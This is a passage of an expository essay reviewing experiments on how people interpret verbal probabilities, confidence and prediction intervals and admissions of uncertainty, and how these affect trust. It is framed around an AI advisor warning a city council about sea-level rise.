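Teigen objects that this research treats words as imperfect numbers, when they convey things that numbers don't. A speaker can use a word to warn, to recommend, or to show that a claim is in dispute. Participants in one of his studies trusted the plain statement that Jack has two cars more than the statement that it is *certain* that he has, presumably because people mention certainty only when someone has doubts. If words are useful for more than stating a probability, they might seem ideal for a question like the collapse of Antarctic ice cliffs, where the advisor has no probability to state.

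The experiments give little support for this. Readers asked about "possible" mostly give a number, and the word also draws their attention to the event happening, while "uncertain" draws it to the event not happening. Researchers have found that people give reasons both for and against the event happening after a phrase like "a fifty-fifty chance", but that phrase states a probability, which the advisor doesn't have. Teigen is right that a phrase's direction is useful when the speaker has a recommendation to make. But if the advisor thinks the city should guard against the collapse because the damage would be so great, it can say so openly. The council can then argue with the reason, which it couldn't do if the advisor only hinted at its view by choosing "possible" over "uncertain".

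Those who prefer words also object that a number suggests more precision than the evidence has. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports an experiment that partly supports them. People who read about a present-day statistic rated it as more uncertain when the uncertainty was stated in words than when it was stated in numbers. Those who saw the numerical version rated it no more uncertain than people who saw no statement of uncertainty. The ratings alone cannot show whether the numbers led readers to underestimate the uncertainty or the words led them to overestimate it, because they do not establish how uncertain the readers should have felt.

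Fear of false precision can also fade with practice. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that began in 2004 to print numbers out of ten beside its verbal forecasts. Its members resisted at first because the figures might look like scientific measurements, but they got used to them, and the numbers drew more attention to the judgments behind the forecasts. Those analysts had judgments to put numbers on, but for the ice cliffs the objection to a single number seems correct.

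A vague word such as "likely" doesn't tell readers how strong the evidence is. Its vagueness comes mostly from differences between readers, and it is no greater when experts disagree than when they have a century of records. If one councillor takes "possible" to mean 30% and another takes it to mean 70%, neither learns that the evidence is thin. Budescu and colleagues propose matching the precision of a message to the precision of the evidence. A range such as 5% to 40% can do this if someone can defend its ends. If nobody can, the advisor has to say outright that no probability is defensible.

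These experiments cannot show how readers would interpret a statement that nobody can estimate the chance of a collapse, because they were designed for statements with an intended number. The researchers count an answer as correct when it matches an official range, and participants have to put the slider somewhere. A participant who understood that nobody can estimate the chance would have no right answer to give. They might choose 50% to mean "I don't know", which would look the same as the answer of someone who thought the odds were even. To test messages about deep uncertainty, researchers would have to let participants answer that no number exists and count that answer as correct.

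## Experiments on how readers interpret intervals and ranges

An advisor who writes "between 0.6 and 1 metre" avoids the ambiguity of words like "likely", but readers still have to work out what the range describes. It might describe an average or a single future event, and it may be valid only if a particular model is right. Even researchers who use such ranges in their own work often misread them.

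### Two intervals from one tide gauge

Suppose a city has recorded its highest tide each year for 100 years. The average is 2 metres, and the yearly figures form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, so about two-thirds of them lie within 0.3 metres of the average.

A *confidence interval* shows how precisely the average of the record estimates the long-run average. The *standard error* of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of years, here 0.3/√100 = 0.03 metres. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 1.94 to 2.06 metres. A *prediction interval* is for a single outcome, such as next year's highest tide. It extends about 1.96 standard deviations to each side, from 1.41 to 2.59 metres.

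With 400 years of records, the confidence interval would be half as wide, but the prediction interval would hardly change. If the council confused the two, took 2.06 metres as the worst it should expect and built a 2.1-metre wall, the sea would top the wall in about 37% of years.

Neither interval accounts for the chance that the model is wrong, because both calculations treat next year as another draw from the same bell curve. If the average sea level rises by half a metre and the high tides rise with it, the yearly maximum will pass 2.59 metres in about 38% of years instead of 2.5%. Van der Bles and colleagues compare this kind of doubt to asking whether a map includes all the islands, rather than whether one island on it exists.

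The choice of model can matter a great deal even when nobody disputes the data. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* reports that the researchers produced 1,253 different models, and that those with more expertise in methods did not agree more closely. Each model can have its own confidence interval, but none of those intervals shows how far the models differ. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* describes how researchers who try several analyses and report the most pleasing one can greatly overestimate an effect, which a traditional confidence interval does not account for.

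### How researchers misread confidence intervals

Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, asked researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine journals to adjust a figure on a website. The figure showed two averages with error bars, and the researchers had to adjust it until the averages were just significantly different. By the usual standard, this means that chance alone would produce a difference that large only 5% of the time.

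The right answer depends on what the bars represent. When two independent averages, measured equally well, only just differ significantly, their 95% confidence intervals overlap by about 29% of their length, while bars of one standard error have a gap between them. The 473 respondents often failed to distinguish the two kinds of bar, and many overlooked that the answer changes if both averages come from the same people measured twice. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) reports that most respondents did not understand how overlap relates to significance. But this rule is rather technical, and a person could get it wrong and still know that a short bar means a precise average.

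In a questionnaire for *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) asked directly about the meaning of a confidence interval. Respondents read that a professor had reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, and marked six statements about it true or false. By the textbook definition, 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true average if people repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time. The definition does not give the probability that any one interval contains the true average, so Hoekstra and colleagues count all six statements as false.

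| Statement, in brief | First-year students who agreed | Researchers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| There is at least a 95% probability that the true average is above 0 | 51% | 38% |
| There is less than a 5% probability that it equals 0 | 55% | 47% |
| The hypothesis that it equals 0 is likely to be wrong | 73% | 86% |
| There is a 95% probability that it lies between 0.1 and 0.4 | 58% | 59% |
| We can be 95% confident that it lies between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 55% |
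| In 95% of repeated studies, it would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 | 66% | 58% |

The 442 first-year psychology students, who had never studied statistical inference, agreed with an average of 3.51 of the six statements. The 118 researchers, from three Dutch universities, agreed with 3.45, and the 34 master's students with 3.24. Only three of the researchers rejected all six. People who rated their own statistical experience more highly did no better.

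### The dispute over the questionnaire

The psychologists Miller and Ulrich objected that several of the statements are true in another common sense of "probability". They take "we can be 95% confident" to mean that the claim comes from a large set of claims, 95% of which are true, and that we have no other way to judge it. They pointed out that respected statisticians have used the phrase in textbooks.

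Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, replied that we often have another way to judge it. Suppose the interval from 0.1 to 0.4 came from ten people whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.21, and we then learn from a reliable source that the true standard deviation is 0.15. The interval is unusually wide because the sample overstated the spread by a factor of 1.4. Among intervals that are too wide by this factor, 99.8% contain the true average. The same interval therefore belongs to one group with a 95% success rate and another with a rate of 99.8%, and the definition of a confidence interval does not determine which to use. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Knight saw this difficulty in unusual cases, but it also arises in a routine calculation like this one.

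Morey and colleagues also looked for signs that respondents used Miller and Ulrich's reading. That reading implies accepting the first five statements and rejecting the sixth, because the true average is fixed and only the interval varies between studies. Of the 151 respondents beyond their first year, 5% answered this way. More tellingly, many answers contradicted each other. Anyone who gives a 95% probability to the range from 0.1 to 0.4 must give at least 95% to everything above 0, but only 51% of those who accepted the first claim accepted the second.

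Another complaint was that the questionnaire contained no correct statements and no "I don't know" option, so every guess of "true" counted as a misunderstanding. A replication in Madrid with 313 first-year and 158 master's students added two statements that its designers considered correct. The first-year students accepted the correct and incorrect statements equally often, as one would expect if they were guessing. The master's students accepted the correct ones more often, but when asked which items they would rather have skipped, only 15 of 144 answered "none".

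The replication did not resolve the dispute, partly because the two sides disagree about which statements are correct. In one of the added statements, the claim that the average is between 0.1 and 0.4 has a 95% chance of being true. Morey and colleagues would presumably reject this statement, since it again attaches 95% to a single interval. The average of 3.5 errors out of six probably exaggerates how many people hold a definite wrong belief, because many of the errors could be guesses. But the contradictory answers are hard to explain unless many respondents had no settled idea of what the interval meant.

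A councillor who reads a 95% confidence interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true value may come to no harm, because under some assumptions the interval has the same ends as the range a precise Bayesian would give that probability. This reading is dangerous when there is a known reason to distrust the calculation, such as a model that leaves out collapsing ice cliffs.

### Precise averages and unpredictable outcomes

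Hofman and colleagues tested whether people confuse the two intervals when making a choice. Online participants imagined competing to slide a boulder farther than an equally skilled opponent, for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

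Some participants saw a chart with 95% confidence intervals based on 1,000 slides. The intervals were about 2 metres wide and far apart, which made the special boulder look like a sure winner. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which were about 60 metres wide and overlapped almost completely. Among the 1,743 people who passed an attention check, those who saw confidence intervals put the chance of winning at 86% on average, compared with 67% for those who saw prediction intervals. The first group would have paid 80 Ice Dollars to rent the boulder, and the second group 50. Someone who cared only about average winnings would have paid 17.5 Ice Dollars.

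The researchers gave some participants a caption with the figures for both kinds of interval. The gap in price was smaller for this group but still present, at 72 versus 54, so the participants still relied partly on the picture even when they had the right numbers.

A second experiment, with 1,830 people after the same check, compared four displays. One kept the confidence intervals but stretched the axis to cover the full spread of individual slides. Another was an animation in which each frame showed one random slide of each boulder, so viewers could see how often the special boulder won.

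| Display | Average price offered | Excess over 17.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 88 | 70.5 |
| Confidence intervals, stretched axis | 70 | 52.5 |
| Prediction intervals | 52 | 34.5 |
| Animation | 49 | 31.5 |

Prediction intervals and the animation cut the overpayment roughly in half, while the stretched axis cut it by a quarter. Some of the remaining overpayment may come from enjoying gambling with play money rather than from misreading, so people's estimates of their chance of winning are better evidence. When the researchers increased the special boulder's true chance of winning from 57% to 76%, the average estimate rose by 10 percentage points among people who saw prediction intervals or the animation, but by only 3 among those who saw confidence intervals.

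Experts also mistake a precise average for low variation in individual outcomes. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) ran three experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw charts of the same findings that showed the precision of the average, the variation in individual outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the precision of the average could substantially overestimate the effect of a treatment. Those who saw both understood the findings more accurately, and on average their other impressions of the research did not change.

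Prediction intervals are not the right choice for every decision. A national fund that insures hundreds of towns cares mostly about the average loss, so it needs a confidence interval for that average. A city with one flood wall needs a prediction interval, because it has to know how high the water might come in a single bad year. An advisor that is unsure which question the reader has in mind can show both intervals and label each with the question it answers.

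Simpler displays can also mislead readers. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, had 104 people answer customers' emails with help from an AI system that ranked eight possible replies. One group saw a decimal score beside each reply and the other saw a coloured traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the system ranked a wrong reply first and the correct one second. In the first case, the scores were 0.50 and 0.24, and the lights were yellow and red. The correct reply was chosen by 96% of those who saw numbers and 84% of those who saw lights. In the second, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. This time 66% of those who saw numbers chose correctly, compared with 88% of those who saw lights. The lights seem to have exaggerated the first difference and hidden the second. Two emails are too few to show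 which format is better in general, but anyone who turns a range into colours has to choose the boundaries between them, and readers will notice those boundaries more than the underlying numbers.

### What readers assume inside a range

Even a reader who knows what a range describes has to guess which values inside it are most likely. Suppose an advisor says the sea will rise by 0.3 to 2 metres. A reader who thinks every value is equally likely will put the chance of more than 1.5 metres at 29%, while one who imagines a peak at 0.8 metres, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero at each end, will put it at 12%.

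In *At Home on the Range?* (2015), Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory report three studies in which people differed substantially in the distribution they imagined behind a range. People who were good with numbers more often imagined something like a bell curve, as did people who saw a best estimate with the range. Seeing a simple graph of the distribution made people's interpretations more alike. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit's *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, a guide for British government analysts, notes that a bare range may suggest that all values are equally probable, while a best estimate may suggest a peak, and advises analysts to choose whichever fits.

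Adding a best estimate can also distract readers from the range. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested four ways of drawing uncertainty, each with and without a mark for the average. Adding the mark slightly biased people's estimates and decisions. The displays that led to the least biased estimates did not lead to the best decisions, so a chart that does well in a comprehension test could still be a poor choice for a council that has to vote.

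Under deep uncertainty, there may be no correct distribution for readers to imagine. If the range runs from 0.3 to 2 metres because two groups of glaciologists disagree, its middle may be a value that neither group expects. A best estimate would imply that one value is the most likely, and a range alone could imply that all values in it are equally likely, but there is no evidence for either. The advisor would do better to give each group's range separately.

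A wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the truth, but it tells people less, and they may take it as a sign that the forecaster doesn't know much. In six experiments published in 2019, Løhre and colleagues found that lay readers associated wide intervals with uncertainty more often and more readily than with certainty, though their judgments depended partly on the wording of the question.

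This is a problem for the proposal by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill that wider ranges should carry higher confidence. "We have high confidence that the rise will be between 0.3 and 2 metres" is sound, but many readers may find high confidence in such a vague forecast odd. Their reaction is partly reasonable, because a wide range often does reflect poor knowledge of the quantity. An advisor could separate confidence in the range from knowledge of the quantity by saying, "We don't know how much the sea will rise, but we are fairly sure it will be less than 2 metres."

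### The hurricane cone

Some readers do not realise that a display shows uncertainty. In experiments on temperature forecasts, the psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues drew an interval around the expected temperature, and some people took its two ends for the daytime high and the overnight low. Joslyn and Sonia Savelli call mistaking a depiction of uncertainty for a definite quantity a *deterministic construal error*. People who see a chart on the evening news are often not told that it shows uncertainty. Joslyn and Savelli point out that researchers usually do tell participants this in advance, so few studies could detect the error.

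The best-known example is the cone on American hurricane maps, which starts at the storm's present position and widens along the forecast path. In the traditional version, the National Hurricane Center draws a circle around each forecast position, and the cone joins the circles. Each circle is large enough to have held the storm's centre in about two-thirds of forecasts over the previous five years, so the centre should fall outside a given circle about one time in three. The cone shows where the centre may go, not how large the storm is, and wind and flooding can reach far beyond its edge.

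Many people misread the cone on hurricane forecast maps. Some think the storm will grow as it travels because the cone widens, and others think a town just outside the cone is safe. In a 2016 study by Ruginski and colleagues that compared several displays, people who saw the cone were more likely to think the storm would grow than people who saw a set of possible tracks. But people who see tracks tend to think a town directly under one of the lines is in more danger than a town between two lines, although the lines are only a sample of possible paths.

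The traditional cone also shows that a range can only be as good as the past cases it is based on. Forecasters use the same circle sizes for a whole season, so the cone for an erratic storm is no wider than the cone for a predictable one. A resident who correctly reads the cone as a two-in-three chance may still misjudge the uncertainty of a particular storm. Hurricane forecasters can check the average against many past storms, but nobody has a record of ice sheets that warmed at the present speed.

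Charts of future sea level often have a similar widening shape. A councillor could easily think the shape means that the sea will swing up and down more as the century goes on, or that the top edge is the highest the water can get. Both would be deterministic construal errors, and the second could lead the city to build the wall too low.

### Stating the model that a range depends on

If a range depends on one model, the advisor has to say so, because readers can't tell from the numbers or the picture. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit tells analysts not to present a range as final when they know it leaves out substantial uncertainties. It adds that if they can quantify very little, it may be better to give no numbers.

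An advisor on the barrier should still give some numbers. The IPCC's range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, for very high emissions, helps planners decide how high to build the first section of a raisable wall. But the range leaves out the collapse of ice cliffs, so the advisor might write, "If emissions are very high and the ice cliffs hold, the sea will probably rise by 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100. If the cliffs collapse, it could rise much further, and nobody can give you a defensible probability of a collapse."

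The condition belongs in the same sentence as the range, because Wintle and colleagues found that readers use an explanation much better there than behind a link. If there is a chart, a caption is probably not enough, because in Hofman and colleagues' experiments even giving the full figures in a caption did not cancel the effect of the picture. The advisor could draw the collapse as a separate bar with its own label. If it were drawn as a paler band around the main range, readers might take it for the improbable tail of a single distribution, and nobody has shown that it is improbable.

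This advice is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments tested whether readers understand that a range depends on a model. Hofman and colleagues chose the distribution of slides, so they knew the right answer was 57%, and participants did not have to question whether the chart fit the boulder. Researchers could test conditional ranges without knowing a correct probability. They could give people the sentence about the ice cliffs and ask what they would expect if satellites showed the cliffs starting to fail. Anyone who still answered "0.6 to 1 metre" would have missed the condition.

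## Experiments on admitting what is not known

An advisor that tells a city council "nobody can give you a defensible probability of a collapse" may lose some of the council's trust. Scientists, doctors and journalists often leave uncertainty out, partly because they fear losing trust in this way, and some researchers have argued that openness about uncertainty does more harm than good. Psychologists have tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust by giving people the same information with and without such an admission and asking how much they trust the information. In these experiments, the information comes from scientists, a government or an unnamed report, so the results may not carry over to AI systems that decline to answer.

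### A sea-level forecast and an unpredictable storm

The closest test of irreducible uncertainty is *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019), which gave a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults a prediction of sea level rise over the next 100 years. Some participants read only that scientists expected the oceans to rise about 4 feet. Some also read a worst case, and others read both a worst case (7 feet) and a best case (1 foot). Half of the participants then read that nobody could measure the full damage because "storm surge could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways."

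Giving both the best and worst cases raised the share of people who reported high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, according to Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm credibility*. Giving only the worst case did not raise trust. Among people who also read about storm surge, the share reporting high trust was 4.9 points lower than among those who saw only the 4-foot estimate. The pattern was the same across education levels and political parties.

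In their abstract, Howe and colleagues conclude only that the storm passage removed the gain, which seems the safer reading. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 196 people. With groups that small, chance alone often produces a gap of 5 points and could produce one of 7.9 points, though less often.

It is also unclear whether the passage conveyed ignorance or just another danger. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe explains that participants also learned that warming would make hurricanes more intense and that the storms would push damaging seawater farther inland. Some readers may have lost trust because the message now sounded alarmist. The result for the message that added only the worst case fits this explanation, since it too extended the prediction only in the bad direction and did not raise trust. Storm surge is also an odd example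 of something nobody can quantify, because tide-gauge records allow fairly good estimates.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by testing two new passages. One would add a danger of known size, such as storms that raise the water by another 3 feet. The other would add no danger, only a statement that the damage could be better or worse than expected and that nobody can say by how much. Without that comparison, the study is weak evidence that people punish scientists for admitting ignorance.

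Howe suggests that scientists could highlight uncertainty with predictable bounds, without overwhelming the public with factors that nobody can quantify. That might be good advice for someone trying to persuade, but an advisor that followed it would tell the council that the sea will probably rise by 0.6 to 1 metre, without mentioning the ice cliffs.

### Ranges and vague warnings

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India, or the rise in global temperature. The unemployment figure was 1,484,000. Some people also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that there was "some uncertainty around this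 estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower." The table shows the average ratings across all three topics.

| What people read | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and vague statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the figure seem less certain but had no statistically detectable effect on trust. The vague statement lowered trust in the figure by one point and also made the writers seem less trustworthy.

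Van der Bles and colleagues combined the four online experiments using a standard measure, *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. For trust in the figure, *d* was −0.15 for a range and −0.55 for a vague statement. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.55 means that the average person who read the vague statement trusted the figure less than about 71% of those who saw no uncertainty did. For the range, that share is 56%, where 50% would mean no difference. Trust in the source fell by 0.21 after a vague statement and hardly changed after a range.

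Small changes in format sometimes affected trust. In the third experiment, people trusted a figure less when they saw "116,000 (±99,000)", but not when they saw the same interval written as "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)". Writing "an estimated 116,000" did not reduce trust, but it did not make the figure seem less certain either. Many people probably read "estimated" as standard news wording.

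The BBC experiment used a real article from October 2019 about the unemployment rate. Some of the 1,531 readers saw the rate given as 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the rate seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in the rate, the statisticians or the journalist. The readers had volunteered to answer the questions and already trusted the statisticians, so the result may not hold for a hostile audience.

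*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports smaller effects from a much larger experiment, with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. On a seven-point scale, adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and had no clear effect on trust in the people who had produced it. Adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 and trust in its producers by 0.12. The top of the range was twice the estimate, so even a wide range can reduce trust only slightly.

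The same team then asked 2,309 people in Britain about either the past week's average daily deaths or a forecast for the coming week. People saw the forecast as less certain than the past week's figure when it came alone or with a range, but they trusted it no less. Adding a range had no detectable effect on trust, although the forecast's range ran from 371 to 1,081 deaths. The vague statement again lowered trust in the number, but this time not in its source. None of the messages in either study raised trust, whereas Howe and colleagues found that giving both bounds did.

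Van der Bles and colleagues suspect that admitting uncertainty seems less like incompetence when the uncertainty is expressed in numbers, because numbers are more precise. Another explanation is that many people who read "somewhat higher or lower" may have imagined a much wider range than the actual one, which they had no way of knowing extended only about 5% either side of the unemployment estimate. If so, it was reasonable for them to trust the figure less.

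An advisor facing deep uncertainty may have no range to give. Every vague statement in these experiments was about a figure that did have a range, which the researchers left out. The experiments did not test a source who explains that no defensible range exists, so they do not show that such a source would suffer the larger loss of trust.

### Evidence of low or unknown quality

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, came closer to deep uncertainty by telling people about the quality of the evidence behind a number. In three experiments with 6,489 people in Britain, everyone read an estimate of how many people would die out of every 100 who tested positive for COVID-19 (8, at the time of the first experiment). Some then read that the evidence was good, poor or of uncertain quality, sometimes with a reason.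 Participants rated how trustworthy the figure was, how likely they were to base their own decisions on it, and how far the government should base its decisions on it. The researchers averaged the last two ratings into a score for intended use.

The table shows how much each statement lowered the ratings (in units of d) compared with no mention of quality. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

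| Added statement about the evidence | Month (2020) | Fall in trust | Fall in intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, because experts disagree | April | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Uncertain, because data are lacking | April | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Uncertain, could be high or low quality | May | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Uncertain, could be high or low quality | July | 0.22* | 0.29 |
| Low quality | July | 0.31 | 0.28 |
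| Low quality, because experts disagree | July | 0.23* | 0.16* |
| Low quality, because data are lacking | July | 0.23* | 0.21* |

People who read that the evidence was good mostly answered like people who read nothing about its quality. (In May, mentioning expert agreement raised trust by 0.24 but did not raise intended use.) A likely explanation is that people assume the evidence behind a scientific figure is good unless someone tells them otherwise. In that case, an advisor that keeps quiet about weak evidence will lead the council to rely on the figure more than it should.

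People discounted evidence of unknown quality about as much as evidence of low quality. They may have taken the remark that the quality was unknown as a hint that it was poor, since a source who brings up quality without being asked probably has some reason to worry about it. Without such a hint, the discount would seem too harsh, because evidence that might be good is better, on average, than evidence known to be poor.

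Schneider and colleagues found no clear difference between the effects of different reasons for the uncertainty, or between giving a reason and giving none. This slightly weakens the case for an AI advisor explaining whether glaciologists lack measurements or disagree about the model. They suggest that the death rate may have been too abstract for people to care why it was uncertain. A council that has to build a wall might care more about the reason.

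They treat the falls in trust and intended use as small to medium effects. These falls are not necessarily harmful, because people ought to rely less on a figure when the evidence for it is poor. The experiments cannot show whether people discounted the figure by the right amount, or what they relied on instead. Someone who ignores the figure of 8 in 100 still has to decide whether to visit an elderly parent, and may use a guess with even less evidence behind it.

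### What happens when the evidence changes

Most of these experiments measured trust immediately after people read the message. But candour may benefit an advisor only later, when new evidence contradicts what it said. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 328 people in Britain in November 2020, before vaccine effectiveness was widely known. Participants imagined a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. In one version, the representative said the vaccine was 60% effective. In the other, the representative gave a range of 50% to 70%, explained that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and added that there might be things "we don't know yet about the vaccine". Everyone then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%.

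Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. Afterwards, both trust and willingness fell, and they fell further among people who had heard the confident version (d = 0.34 for each). The candid version reduced the drop even though 40% was outside the range it gave.

It is hard to tell which part of the candid announcement caused its effect. The confident announcement also promised that the vaccine would "significantly drive down the infection rate" and allow the government to lift restrictions, while the candid one expressed this only as a hope. People may have been reacting to a broken promise rather than to the lack of a range.

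Two other experiments also found that disclosing uncertainty early limited later losses of confidence or trust. Stedtnitz and colleagues found that showing people an interval around a vaccine's safety and effectiveness did not reduce their belief in the statistics or their willingness to take the vaccine. When the outcome was worse than expected but within the interval, people who had seen the interval lost less confidence in the vaccine. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a health authority's statement that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. When the finding later changed, trust fell less if the authority had admitted uncertainty at the start.

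The announcements were invented, and participants read the correction within minutes. Sea-level projections change over years, and by then the council may have new members and may have forgotten what its advisor said. The earlier warning might then offer less protection, or an official might find it in the council's records and remember who gave it.

### Two meta-analyses

Researchers have tried to answer the question by averaging results from many experiments. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and sorted the messages by the kind of uncertainty they described. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies that compared a source who communicated uncertainty with one who did not.

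| | Guo and colleagues | Dries and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Credibility and attitudes | Trust in the source |
| Gaps in knowledge | Credibility +0.09, attitudes no clear effect | Not averaged separately in the main result |
| Disagreement or conflicting evidence | Credibility no clear effect, attitudes −0.12 | Not averaged separately in the main result |
| Limits of measurement | Credibility no clear effect, attitudes −0.15 | Not averaged separately in the main result |
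| Overall | Effects differ by kind of uncertainty | No effect, with null results in 23 of 28 studies |

The two are compatible, since every effect in the table is small. On average, admitting uncertainty does not seem to change a source's reputation much.

Guo and colleagues' most relevant result here concerns gaps in knowledge, which they call "epistemic uncertainty". One example is the statement that experts on earthquake risk have little evidence to guide them. They count "it could be somewhat higher or lower" as a limit of measurement. Neither statement contains a number, but only the one about earthquakes gives a reason for its absence. Guo and colleagues suggest that people blame gaps in knowledge on the complexity of nature, but blame imprecise measurements on the scientists. This would help an advisor that has to explain why nobody can estimate the chance of a collapse.

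However, Guo and colleagues call the explanation preliminary, and a d of 0.09 is tiny. The experiments being compared also had different topics and audiences, so the kind of uncertainty may not have caused the difference. A better test would randomly assign people to read either "it could be higher or lower" or "nobody has the measurements needed to give a range" about the same figure.

How an advisor describes a disagreement may also affect the advisor's credibility. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues describe research on the credibility of sources discussing whether aluminium causes Alzheimer's disease. The sources seemed less credible when half of the experts claimed there was a link and half denied it than when all of them agreed that the matter was uncertain. Glaciologists who disagree about whether the ice cliffs will collapse may well agree that nobody can give a defensible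 probability. An advisor could report both facts, but it should not use the agreement to hide the disagreement.

Only seven of the studies that Dries and colleagues reviewed had no major design flaw. The average effect was also null for those seven, but a small effect would be easy to miss with so few studies. Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026), a magazine's summary of the review, reports that 18 of the 28 studies included some uncertainty in the version that was supposed to have none, often through words such as "about" or "maybe". The 12-country experiment, for example, told everyone that "about 17%" of older patients needed hospital care. This may have mattered little in that case, since van der Bles and colleagues found that people barely notice such words. Nearly all the studies also used invented messages, so people had no history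 with the source and nothing to lose by trusting it.

### Opposite reactions that cancel out

An average effect near zero could mean that almost nobody reacts to an admission of uncertainty, or that many react in opposite directions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found evidence for opposite reactions. They suspected that people would welcome doubts about evidence they disliked and resent doubts about evidence they agreed with.

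In their larger experiment, 1,001 Americans rated how strongly they believed that extreme weather had become more common in the United States since 1900. They then read either that hurricanes had become more frequent or that they had not, with or without a statement that this evidence was uncertain. People trusted the information much more when it matched what they already believed, but this link almost disappeared when the statement was included.

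The reported regression shows how the reactions cancel. Let z be how closely the evidence matched a person's beliefs, measured in standard deviations from the average. Admitting uncertainty changed trust in the information by about

0.02 − 0.40z

standard deviations. For someone whose beliefs matched the evidence unusually well (z = 1), trust fell by 0.38. For someone whose beliefs clashed with it to the same degree (z = −1), trust rose by 0.42. At the average, the effect was 0.02, which a meta-analysis would record as nothing.

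On both sides of the climate debate, hedging lowered people's trust in a hurricane report that matched their belief about whether extreme weather had increased, and raised their trust in one that contradicted it. A smaller experiment with 601 Americans, about whether COVID-19 vaccines are linked to a form of facial paralysis, found the same overall pattern. When the researchers analyzed the reports of a link and of no link separately, however, the pattern was clear only for the report of no link.

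In the fourth experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, however, people's views on immigration did not affect how they responded to uncertainty about British migration figures. Dries and colleagues suggest that the messages were not controversial enough. The article used in the experiment described net migration from the European Union as the lowest since 2013 but still adding to the population, so perhaps neither side saw it as a challenge to its views.

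If the result holds for a council, councillors who already expect a large rise in sea level would trust a warning less if the advisor admitted what it didn't know, and sceptical councillors would trust it more. The two groups would end up closer together, which could help a council that has to agree on one sea wall. The average trust rating would stay the same, so checking only the average would not reveal either shift.

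One person's opposite judgments of a source can also cancel out. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* points out that admitting uncertainty may make a source seem more honest but less competent. In one study it cites, 66% of people thought a source more honest for discussing the uncertainty in its numbers. A single question about trust could miss both changes. Both would matter to a council, which might believe its advisor's account of the ice sheets but doubt the advisor's competence and look for another.

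### Trust, understanding and choice

An advisor needs people to understand what is unknown and to choose sensibly given that. Most of these experiments study trust, which is easier to measure than understanding or the quality of people's choices.

| Experiment | Trust | Understanding or belief | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | In scientists | Acceptance of the message, seriousness of the problem | None reported |
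| Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) | In the figure and its source | How uncertain the figure seemed | None reported |
| *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* | In the figure and its source | How uncertain the figure seemed | None reported |
| Schneider and colleagues | In the figure | How certain the figure seemed | Intended use of the figure |
| Batteux and colleagues | In the government representative | How effective the vaccine seemed | Intention to be vaccinated |
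| Dries and colleagues (2025) | In the information and its source | Self-rated understanding, later beliefs | Willingness to share the information |

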